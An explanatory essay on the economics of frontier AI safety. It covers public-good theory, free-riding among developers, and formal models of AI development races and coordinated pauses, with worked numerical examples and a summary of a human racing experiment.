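# Incentives for frontier AI developers to serve the public good: rewards, penalties and the limits of self-regulation

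## What does it mean to treat AI as a public good?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. In late 2026 there are only a handful. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and a few Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi, compete with models that anyone can download. All are commercial businesses that hope to earn back what they spend on researchers, chips and electricity.

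AI developers' products also affect people who are not their customers. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides on the action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that lets users make intimate images of people without their consent. The victim bears the harm, which does not appear among the developer's costs.

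Much of the argument about frontier AI is about how to make developers take their effects on the public into account. A government can reward developers with money or other advantages for serving the public, or penalize them for failing to. It can also rely on self-regulation, in which a company or an industry writes its own rules and handles any enforcement itself. People on all sides of this argument often call AI, or AI safety, a public good. The phrase has a technical meaning and a loose one, and only the technical meaning gives a reason to expect markets to provide too little of a good.

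### Two tests and four candidates

A good is non-rival if one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and non-excludable if nobody can keep out people who have not paid. Paul Samuelson introduced non-rivalry to modern economics in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added non-excludability in 1959. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains, economists now usually reserve the term "public good" for goods that are both. National defence is the standard example, while a grain of rice is neither. A film in a cinema is what economists call a club good, because it is non-rival until the seats run out but the owner can turn people away at the door. Fish stocks are the reverse, since nobody can easily fence them off and every catch leaves fewer fish.

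The tests don't depend on who owns a good, who pays for it or whether it benefits society. This matters when we apply them to AI, because people treat at least four different things as one.

Access to a frontier model is not a public good, because the developer sells subscriptions and can cut users off. It is close to a club good, since one person's use takes little away from another's except when computing capacity runs short. It would remain one if a government ran the model and gave every citizen a login, because the government could still withhold the login. Downloadable models are harder to classify. Once a company has released the file, it cannot realistically stop people from copying it, and a copy leaves the original intact. But the chips that run the file are as rival and excludable as any other machine.

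Published safety knowledge is a public good. If a researcher publishes a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its user, every developer can use the method, and one developer's use doesn't leave less for others. Publication matters because the researcher's employer could have kept the method secret or patented it.

The absence of a catastrophe fits the definition of a public good most clearly. If no AI system helps anyone start a pandemic this year, everyone benefits, including people who did nothing to prevent one and people who thought the precautions excessive.

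"Public benefit" is also used loosely to mean serving everyone. An AI tutor that helps millions of children for a monthly fee benefits the public in this sense, as does bread. Neither is a public good, and shops supply bread fairly well. There may be good reasons to subsidise the tutor for poor families, but they are reasons of fairness and need a separate argument.

### How much safety is enough?

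For an ordinary good, each buyer stops when one more unit is worth no more than its price. A public good works differently because everyone consumes the same unit, so the value of that unit is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. Samuelson's condition for the right amount is therefore

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person (what that person would give up for one more unit), and so on through all n people, and MC is the marginal cost of producing the unit. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, puts it as a difference between two diagrams: economists add demand curves sideways for private goods and upwards for public ones. The bread example in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* shows that the same formula covers the ordinary case. Nobody else places any value on your bread, so every term in the sum is zero except yours.

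A developer that decides alone considers only its own benefit from safety. It invests until its own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, however much others would gain from further investment.

The condition is hard to apply. Bergstrom points out that what people would give up for a public good generally depends on what they have, so the right amount changes with the distribution of income. People also have a reason to understate what a good is worth to them if the government will tax them based on their answer. With AI, nobody knows the size of the harm either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, is one attempt to estimate it. For 18 of 24 risks, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more if companies and governments carried on as usual. With cost-effective precautions, only five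 stayed above 10%.

If those figures are anywhere near right, the public's stake is enormous. But they are opinions, and the survey report acknowledges that bias may have inflated them. The survey also counts a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and one very bad hurricane can cause a loss that large. I think the survey supports the claim that cheap precautions are worth their cost to society, but it is very little help to a regulator who needs to know by how much the benefits exceed the cost.

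### A measure that costs 10

A small example shows what goes wrong. One of three competing developers could pay 10 to develop a safety measure that all three could then use for free. The measure is worth 4 to each developer and 30 to everyone else.

It is worth something to the developers because safety has commercial value. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list the usual reasons: customers prefer safer products, failures damage a company's reputation, and accidents bring lawsuits and regulation. Developers also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) raises the prospect of an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 American nuclear accident, which would make the public lose trust in the whole industry. The 30 stands for harm to people who have no dealings with the developers. Askell and colleagues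 compare it to a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car.

| What happens | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A pays alone | −6 | 4 | 4 | 30 | 32 |
| All three split the cost | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 30 | 32 |
| A pays and receives a public reward of 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 23 | 32 |
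| Nobody pays and A owes a penalty of 7 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The measure costs 10 and brings society 42, but no developer will pay for it alone, because that would mean spending 10 to get 4. Each would prefer a competitor to pay, since it would then get its 4 for nothing. Enjoying a benefit that others have paid for is called free-riding. If all three developers reason this way, none will adopt the measure.

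An industry agreement could make the measure worth funding, but only narrowly. Together the three developers gain 12 from a measure that costs 10, so each can pay 3.33 and come out 0.67 ahead. Any two of them would gain only 8, so a developer that withdraws cannot expect the other two to continue without it. But the agreement works only if each promise is conditional on the others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the problem, two neighbours each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If one has committed to the project and the other backs out, the first pays the full 150 and loses 50 while the second listens for free.

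A larger weakness of an industry agreement than broken promises is that it leaves out the benefits to everyone outside the industry. Suppose the measure costs 13. The three developers together gain only 12 from it, so they lose money even if they trust one another completely. Yet the measure is worth 42 to the world, because everyone else gains 30. The same problem arises at any cost between 12 and 42.

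An outside reward or penalty can make paying worthwhile for a developer. Developer A loses 6 by paying alone, so a reward of more than 6 makes paying the better choice. A penalty of more than 6 for not paying has the same effect. This assumes that A expects nobody else to pay. If A expects B to pay, waiting is worth 4 to A and paying is worth −6, so the incentive has to exceed 10. A government that wants one developer to act should therefore specify which one.

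Six is the sum needed to tip a yes-or-no decision. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian works out the penalty when the parties instead choose how much effort to make. If the risk depends on their total effort, he finds that the penalty should fall on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply and should equal the loss that a failure imposes on everyone else, which is 38 in the example. A developer that faces the full 38 would weigh each additional bit of effort as society would, which economists call internalising an externality.

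This crude example leaves out the race between developers, in which one that spends time on safety may lose its lead as well as its 10. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models when profit-seeking firms would slow down anyway. The example also treats the 4 as fixed, although competition can change it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may still invest too little, because it does not receive the full value its safety work creates. This result is theoretical, and it is more plausible for faults that customers can see, such as abusive or false output, than for a rare disaster that no customer would connect with a purchase.

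People also free-ride less than pure self-interest would predict. In a typical laboratory experiment, ten students receive €10 each and decide in private how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone gives everything, each leaves with €20, but a student who gives nothing while the others give everything leaves with €28. Purely self-interested players would give nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that total contributions usually land between 40% and 60% of the level that would be best for the group. They rise when players can talk face to face and fall as the game goes on. Companies with shareholders may behave differently from students, although Askell and colleagues treat pure profit-seeking as a worst case, not as a description of how companies actually behave. Still, the decline over repeated rounds suggests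 that early cooperation may not last.

### Whose effort counts

The example assumed that one payment protects everybody, which is true of some safety work but badly wrong about the rest. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished public goods by how individual efforts combine. Society gets the sum of everyone's contributions under total effort, the smallest single contribution under weakest effort (his "weakest link"), and the largest under best effort (his "best shot"). Varian explains the idea with city walls. If defence depends on the overall strength of one wall, every builder's work adds to it. If attackers climb over at the lowest point, only the stretch built by whoever did the least matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest one counts.

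Hirshleifer showed that voluntary supply falls short by less under weakest effort than under total effort, and by more under best effort. Under weakest effort, the smallest contribution decides the outcome, so a contributor who slacks off also lowers its own result. Under best effort, only the largest contribution matters, so everyone can wait for somebody else to provide it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this with people who moved in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

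Finding a new safety method is mostly a best-effort problem, because one laboratory's discovery can serve all the others. Using the method is closer to a weakest-effort problem, because a single careless developer can cause the disaster that the rest have worked to prevent. A careless developer whose model is too weak to do such damage poses little of this risk. Total effort matters for work that accumulates, such as building a shared set of safety tests.

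In the weakest-effort version of the example, each of the three developers must spend 10 on its own safeguards, and the benefits of 4, 4, 4 and 30 arrive only if all three do. Society should want this, since the total benefit is still 42 and the total cost is 30. But the developers together would spend 30 to gain 12, and no agreement among them can make that profitable. A penalty of more than 6 on each developer that fails to comply would be enough, provided each expects the other two to comply. If a developer expects the others to cheat, its own spending would achieve nothing, so the penalty has to exceed 10.

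So Hirshleifer's finding that people free-ride on one another only mildly under weakest effort is little comfort here, because the problem in this version of the example is the 30 that falls outside the group. Varian adds that under weakest effort, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everybody, and that when costs differ, systems become less reliable as more parties join. Each new frontier developer therefore raises the chance that at least one is careless. Varian's remedy is a minimum standard of care, with liability for any party that falls below it.

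### Shared responsibility and the developers' own

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to apply these ideas to AI. Its sixteen co-authors come from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, and they note that not all of them agree with every point. Their central claim is the familiar one that markets may supply too little safety, because its benefits spread across the world while the costs fall on whoever provides it. They extend this argument to governments, which may underinvest in safety for fear that rivals will spend the same money on gaining a military or commercial advantage.

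Only some parts of AI safety are public goods. The computing power, funding and skilled people that safety research needs are rival and excludable, but the knowledge it produces is often neither. Some of that knowledge, such as procedures for responding to accidents or mechanisms for shutting a system down, has little to do with making models more capable. Other research advances both safety and capability. For example, research into how a model reaches its answers can help an overseer catch dangerous behaviour, but it can also help a competitor build a stronger model. This gives developers and governments a reason to keep such research secret, and it allows a company to present an advance in capability as a contribution to safety.

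Blomquist and colleagues worry most that the label "global public good" could dilute responsibility for AI safety by making it sound like everybody's job. Many people now reasonably hold that safety is the job of the leading developers and the states that host them. Blomquist and colleagues want broad cooperation that keeps the leading developers accountable.

In the worked example, the first version of the measure costs 10 and is worth 42, of which 30 goes to the public. If those who benefit should pay in proportion, taxpayers owe about 7 and the developers about 3. If those who create the danger should pay to remove it, the developers owe all 10. The measure gets built either way, so Samuelson's condition cannot be used to choose between these rules. The choice depends on who is assumed to owe what to whom. People who describe safety as a good that developers supply will tend to think of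 rewards, while those who describe the risk as a harm that developers impose will tend to think of penalties.

Critics of the label also object that talk of public goods presents the state as a fixer of markets and draws attention away from who owns the product and who goes without. Blomquist and colleagues cite work that makes this objection about access to COVID-19 vaccines. It applies easily to AI, because a few companies own the models and keep the profits, and calling such a business a "public good" flatters it.

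I think the critics are right to object to the loose use of "public good" but wrong to object to the technical one. Protection from an AI catastrophe is a public good whoever owns the models, just as British lighthouses were public goods even though dues collected from shipowners in port often paid for them. But that doesn't justify a developer calling its own product a public good, since it can shut out anyone who doesn't pay. The two tests for a public good also don't settle whether the public should own part of these companies or share in their profits.

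## Why would developers who fear a catastrophe still race?

Some heads of AI companies publicly warn of ruinous outcomes while pushing hard to build the technology (UChicago Harris, 2026). The race between developers may explain this, because arriving first brings an extra reward, which the example of the safety measure that costs 10 left out. These leaders may instead be insincere, or each may believe that their company will be more careful than the others, but formal models of races show that sincere, well-informed people could behave in the same way.

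### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c, then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

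Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability lies between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

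s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and both e and μ equal to 1, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity in the two-team race falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety.

Every team in this model wants to avoid a disaster and judges its probability correctly. But each accepts slightly more risk for a slightly better chance of winning. Its rivals do the same, so everyone's chance of winning stays the same while the risk of disaster rises. If both teams in the first two-team race know each other's capabilities as well as their own, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader takes risks when it sees a rival close behind.

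Askell and colleagues applied this reasoning to companies. A company that spends less on safety can expect to finish higher in the race and push its competitors down, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety spending. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. The cuts can continue until winning is worth almost nothing to the winner, and the companies end up in roughly the same positions as if they had all been careful.

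### The price of one more month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies the race and distinguishes two reasons for it. The first is that a developer ignores the losses its speed may cause its rivals, and the second is the prize for arriving early.

Gan models three developers going through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) to use for making models more capable. More of this research ends the period sooner, but gives people less time to learn how to make each new level of capability safe. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the future profits of all three.

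A developer will accept a month's delay only if it removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates at which a catastrophe would strike. At low levels, this is close to the probability of a catastrophe. For example, a cumulative hazard of 0.12 means a chance of about 11%. V is the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes when every developer slows down together.

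If a common rule limits all developers at once, one of them still wins the prize whatever the pace, so a delay only postpones the industry's profits. Gan sets the cost of waiting, the discount rate r, at 0.25% a month. The industry accepts another month of delay whenever V is at least r.

If there are N developers, each accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so a developer that waits alone removes only V/N. Its rivals also benefit from that reduction, but a developer deciding alone counts only the protection of its own business.

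A developer also loses more by waiting alone, because it falls behind. In Gan's model, every surviving developer has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π, which Gan sets at 3B. The sensitivity of the contest to timing, κ, is set at 0.075 per month. If N developers start level, falling one month behind lowers a developer's chance of winning by about κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N), or 1.7 percentage points with three developers. A developer with a one-in-three chance of winning expects 2B in all, B from its business and B from the prize. Losing 1.7 points of its chance at 3B reduces that total by 0.05B, or 2.5%.

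The general expression for that 2.5% is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half. So a racing developer accepts the month only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three developers, Nr is 0.75% a month, of which 0.25 percentage points are ordinary impatience and 0.50 come from ignoring the rivals' losses. The contest adds 7.5 points, bringing a company's hurdle for accepting the delay to about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, the same company's hurdle would be 0.25%, so competition raises it 33-fold.

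The racing developers spend half their compute on research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the risk is 6%. That rule drastically cuts research, to 0.06% of compute, and progress continues only because Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months. If the developers may delay by no more than 12 months, the best common rule leaves a risk of 47%.

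Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint profit and gives no weight to anyone else's losses, so three selfish companies would choose the 69 months if they could bind one another. The gap Gan describes is between what the companies choose separately and what suits them jointly. It adds to the gap in the last section's example, between what suits the industry and what suits the public.

### An assumed risk and a fitted contest

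The 75% is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. Gan also assumed that racing developers use half their compute for research, and chose κ to produce that result. The contest's 7.5 is therefore what impatience and the neglect of rivals' losses left unexplained, and nobody measured it in a market. The calculation does support the claim that if the danger is that great and companies still race that fast, something besides impatience and indifference to rivals must be driving them.

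The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. In Gan's calculation, removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer instead starts by taking full account of the hazard its own research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted harm multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts only a third of the harm gives three times the relative weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

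Gan also recalculates everything for an assumed risk of 25%.

| | Assumed risk of 75% | Assumed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Racing developer's hurdle, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| How much of the gap closes if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| How much closes if it goes after the neglect of rivals' losses | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

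At the lower risk, the neglect of rivals' losses explains more of the gap than the prize does, on average. Below a risk of about 12%, the fitting procedure breaks down because impatience and that neglect would already push developers past the assumed pace. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates below that threshold, at 5% to 10%, but replies that those surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff and that the risk should be higher if one happens. The reply is fair, but it doesn't establish that the risk is 25%, let alone 75%. At a risk of 5%, another month of delay from the assumed pace would remove a hazard of only 0.31%, so the case for slowing down would be weak even under a common rule.

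The result, including the 69-month figure, also depends on safety researchers making progress during the delay. If nobody learned anything, the world would just spend longer living with dangerous systems. In Gan's calibration, V would then be negative, a racing developer would not choose to wait, and a common rule would not require waiting.

### Does it matter how many companies compete?

In Gan's main case, each additional developer makes the others race harder. The hurdle is 5.0% a month and the risk is 53% with two developers, 8.3% and 75% with three, and 10.6% and 81% with four. With four developers, all compute goes to research except the fixed 5% for safety.

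In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs a wide range of mental work at or above human level, and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. Gan gives every newcomer its own compute, but Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also consider the case where more firms share a fixed industry total. The firms then shift more of that total towards speed, and AGI becomes more dangerous if it arrives.

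They also find a critical number of companies beyond which companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. As a crude example, suppose the first company to build AGI earns 100 if the system is safe, but there is a 20% chance that it isn't, in which case every company loses 100, including those that stayed out. With two equal competitors, each expects to earn 40 from the prize and lose 20 from the danger, for a net gain of 20. With ten, each expects to earn 8 and lose 20, for a net loss of 12, so all ten would prefer that nobody raced. But a company that drops out alone still faces the 20% risk from the other nine, so it expects to lose 20 instead of 12. As Dziuda puts it in UChicago Harris's account, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

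On this view, a chief executive can believe that AGI is a bad bet, build it anyway and sincerely ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita says that companies may support industry-wide rules because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. He doesn't claim that every such request is sincere, and we can't use the model to identify which ones are.

Giving each firm more money or chips always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether there are more or fewer firms than the critical number. More resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can spend more on precautions as well as on speed, but they raise the danger when there are many. A government that restricted access to chips could therefore make AGI less safe if only a few firms were developing it.

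Adding competitors does not always increase the danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analysed players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold, and found that additional players make everyone less reckless. In this model the danger arises once there is a second competitor, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. In another of his models, extra competitors increase recklessness. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can lower the risk too. This happens when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team becomes less likely to win.

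Gan's result is weaker under a different assumption about danger. In the main case, the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same however many developers there are. If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount of hazard, newcomers can lead the others to do less research, though total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five. A regulator deciding whether to allow a merger would need to know which of these assumptions fits the industry, and none of the four models was designed to determine this.

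### Waiting for a rival to go first

Companies can also be too slow to release AI systems. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies that must each decide when to release a new AI system. Each can release its system now or spend a period testing it privately, which gives an imperfect indication of whether it is safe. A release shows everyone whether the system is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it isn't. The first company to release gains a larger market share.

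Because the two systems rest on similar technology, each firm can also learn about its own product from the other's release. This gives each an incentive to free-ride by waiting while its rival takes the risk, then deciding with better information. When private tests are poor, joint profit would sometimes be highest if both firms released early, but only one of them does, or neither.

The opposite mistake happens when private tests are good. The firms would do best to test first, but each may release early to avoid losing customers to the other. Similar technology makes this more likely, because releasing first gives a firm an advantage over its rival only if both systems turn out to be safe, and similar systems tend to be safe or unsafe together. Sometimes a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to, which Choi and his co-authors call a race driven by fear of missing out.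 In that case, both firms could also have waited, and neither would have wanted to release early.

As the probability of an unsafe system rises, the firms in this model go from releasing too early to releasing too little, and finally to holding back as they would if they acted jointly. So fear can stop a race if it is strong enough. But this result depends on a harm that firms can survive and reverse. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, and its rivals can learn from the episode, but nobody could learn from a catastrophe that destroyed the industry, which is the event Gan and Bueno de Mesquita have in mind. The model also concerns the release of a finished system, and a company can delay a release while continuing to train more capable models.

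### A race with real players

All of this is theory, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave by having pairs play competing companies. The main analysis covers 338 of the 471 participants recruited online, after exclusions for reasons such as failing a comprehension test or losing a partner.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100, or the two split it if they tied. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the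 share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

The payoffs give players a strong incentive to play Unsafe occasionally. In a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and faces only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected payoff of about 99. If both always play Unsafe, each can expect about 7.

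Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices in the race. Behaviour in the 10% treatment, which the researchers added later, did differ from the other two. The regressions point to more Unsafe play when the risk was low, as one would expect, although a figure caption in the paper states the reverse.

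The findings behind the paper's title are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. The clearest is that people copied their rivals. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if a rival had chosen it in the previous round. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, this effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

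The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after rounds in which both had played Safe, but this result was only just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The game's rules could also explain the behaviour without fear. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models play the same game, points out that both companies build up risk but only the one in front can suffer the setback, so a player who is losing has less reason to be careful.

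Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition makes people act less safely than they would alone. An Unsafe choice left the rival with fewer points and perhaps without the prize, but only the player who took the risk could suffer the setback. The game therefore leaves out the central externality, an accident that harms other people. The experiment does tentatively support one step in the race to the bottom, in which one competitor's carelessness encourages another's.

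### How large is the prize for being first?

Most of these models give a large reward for arriving first, and Gan's results are very sensitive to its size. If the prize falls from half of the industry's value to a quarter and κ stays the same, research falls from 50% of compute to 8% and the risk from 75% to 49%. If a head start counts for twice as much, research hits its upper limit and the risk reaches 81%. The value Gan chose for a head start implies that a developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. That seems plausible, but a much smaller advantage would too.

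Choi and his co-authors give three reasons to expect a substantial first-mover advantage. Users generate data that improves the product, which attracts more users. A company with a better model can use it to develop the next one faster. And customers find it hard to switch once an AI system has learned their habits and become part of their work. Askell and colleagues argue that latecomers have advantages too. They can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the regulations are clearer, and some studies of other industries find that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. AI development may also have no end point, in which case companies would compete to stay ahead indefinitely, and a company with a big lead would have less reason to trade safety for speed.

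The models also assume that safety work slows a developer down. As Askell and colleagues point out, this can hold even if safety work speeds up development somewhat, so long as the same money would speed it up more elsewhere. Better safety methods would reduce the risk, but racing companies may use part of the improvement to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if nobody changed pace, but the developers respond by doing more research, and the risk falls only to 66%.

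Customers barely appear in the models of Armstrong and Gan. Developers in Gan's model lose no revenue when they move chips from serving customers to research, whereas a real company would lose sales and so has a reason to go slower. Buyers also reward reliability, as in Tsoy's market model, but only the kind they can see. A developer can therefore earn a deserved reputation for dependable products while taking part in a dangerous race.

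Drug companies also gain a great deal from being first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market already make them bear more of the cost of their failures. In 2019 they judged that AI companies had the same kinds of incentives, but that these were weaker.

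## What would it take for competing developers to slow down together?

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask why firms that all want to stop might fail to stop.

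The model has two firms. Each improves its technology at a steady rate until it stops, and a firm that has stopped cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The likelihood of a disaster at any moment depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. Once both firms have stopped, the danger disappears and each keeps earning from what it has already built.

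A firm continually compares how fast further development would raise its profit with the hazard. While the gain is larger, it keeps developing whatever its rival does. Once the hazard is larger, it wants to stop if its rival stops too. Stopping alone is worse than stopping together, because the hazard continues and the rival takes its customers.

### When each firm sees the other stop

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, development will not go past a certain ceiling, which is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level. When one firm stops there, its rival becomes the only source of danger and faces a competitor that will never improve. The rival then gains too little from continuing, so it stops too. Because the first firm can expect this, it loses nothing by stopping first, and neither firm has a reason to go past the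 ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms.

Firms that stop within a bound may still stop too late to avoid a disaster. In one of their examples, two firms compete for shares of a market, and the hazard starts at 0.2 per year (if we read the model's unit of time as a year) and grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year. If the firms always split the market equally, they stop after one year, and the chance of a disaster by then is about 22%. If a technological lead wins a larger share, they can continue for three and a half years, by which time the chance is about 78%. Both firms behave rationally, have full information and stop together, but they consider only their own profits, and a disaster is still likely in the second case.

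### When the news travels slowly

A company may not know for some time whether a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh include this in their model as a random delay before a company learns of the other's decision. During the delay, the company that stopped first loses business while the danger continues.

They illustrate this with a case in which a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 25% a year, and future profits are discounted at 10% a year. The hazard is 1 per year, so a disaster has a 63% chance of striking within the first year. If both firms stop now, each firm's future is worth 10 times its current annual profit. If they race forever, it is worth 1.18 times that profit. If one firm stops and its rival never finds out, the future of the firm that stopped is worth only 0.74 times its current annual profit.

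Whether stopping first pays depends on how long the rival takes to notice. With α for the gain from a firm's own progress, β for the loss from its rival's, r for the discount rate and λ for the hazard, racing forever is self-enforcing if the average delay exceeds

(λ − α + β)/(rα)

which is 15 years in this case. Neither firm would then gain by stopping alone, so both may continue until disaster strikes. They could still stop together, but nothing in their incentives guarantees it. With a shorter delay, every outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing its plan (an equilibrium) involves stopping eventually. But each firm would rather stop second, so development overshoots the ceiling while they wait for each other. The overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

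Fifteen years is a long time for a firm not to notice that a competitor has given up. Even if the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the limit is seven years. So, at least in this example, slow detection is a fairly weak explanation for an endless race between firms that trust each other's judgement.

### A rival that might never stop

Doubt about whether the rival is willing to stop does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. They call this type "crazy", but a sane developer that thinks the danger is small would behave the same way. Here, a firm's "trust" means the probability it assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

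Either both firms can stop on a date they both expect, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the same example, with a hazard of 1.

| Average delay before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | Trust below which both always race forever | Trust above which racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% |
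| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 15 months | 11% | 13% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |

Between the two levels of trust, the firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Above the higher level, a firm does better by stopping first if its rival seems too likely to keep racing, which limits how often two willing firms fail to stop. With a two-year delay and 50% trust, they race forever at most 4% of the time.

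Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also makes it less dangerous to cheat on a joint stop. Suppose both firms are due to stop today. Either could keep developing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and then stop too. The hazard continues while the cheating firm waits, so cheating is much more tempting when proof takes months than when it takes years. If both firms cheat, neither stops. The trust needed for a joint stop therefore rises from 6.9% to 11% as the detection delay falls from four years to 15 months.

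For a firm with 8.3% trust, a joint stop is possible if detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average. If detection takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A government could therefore make matters worse if it improved monitoring only enough to bring detection time into the middle range.

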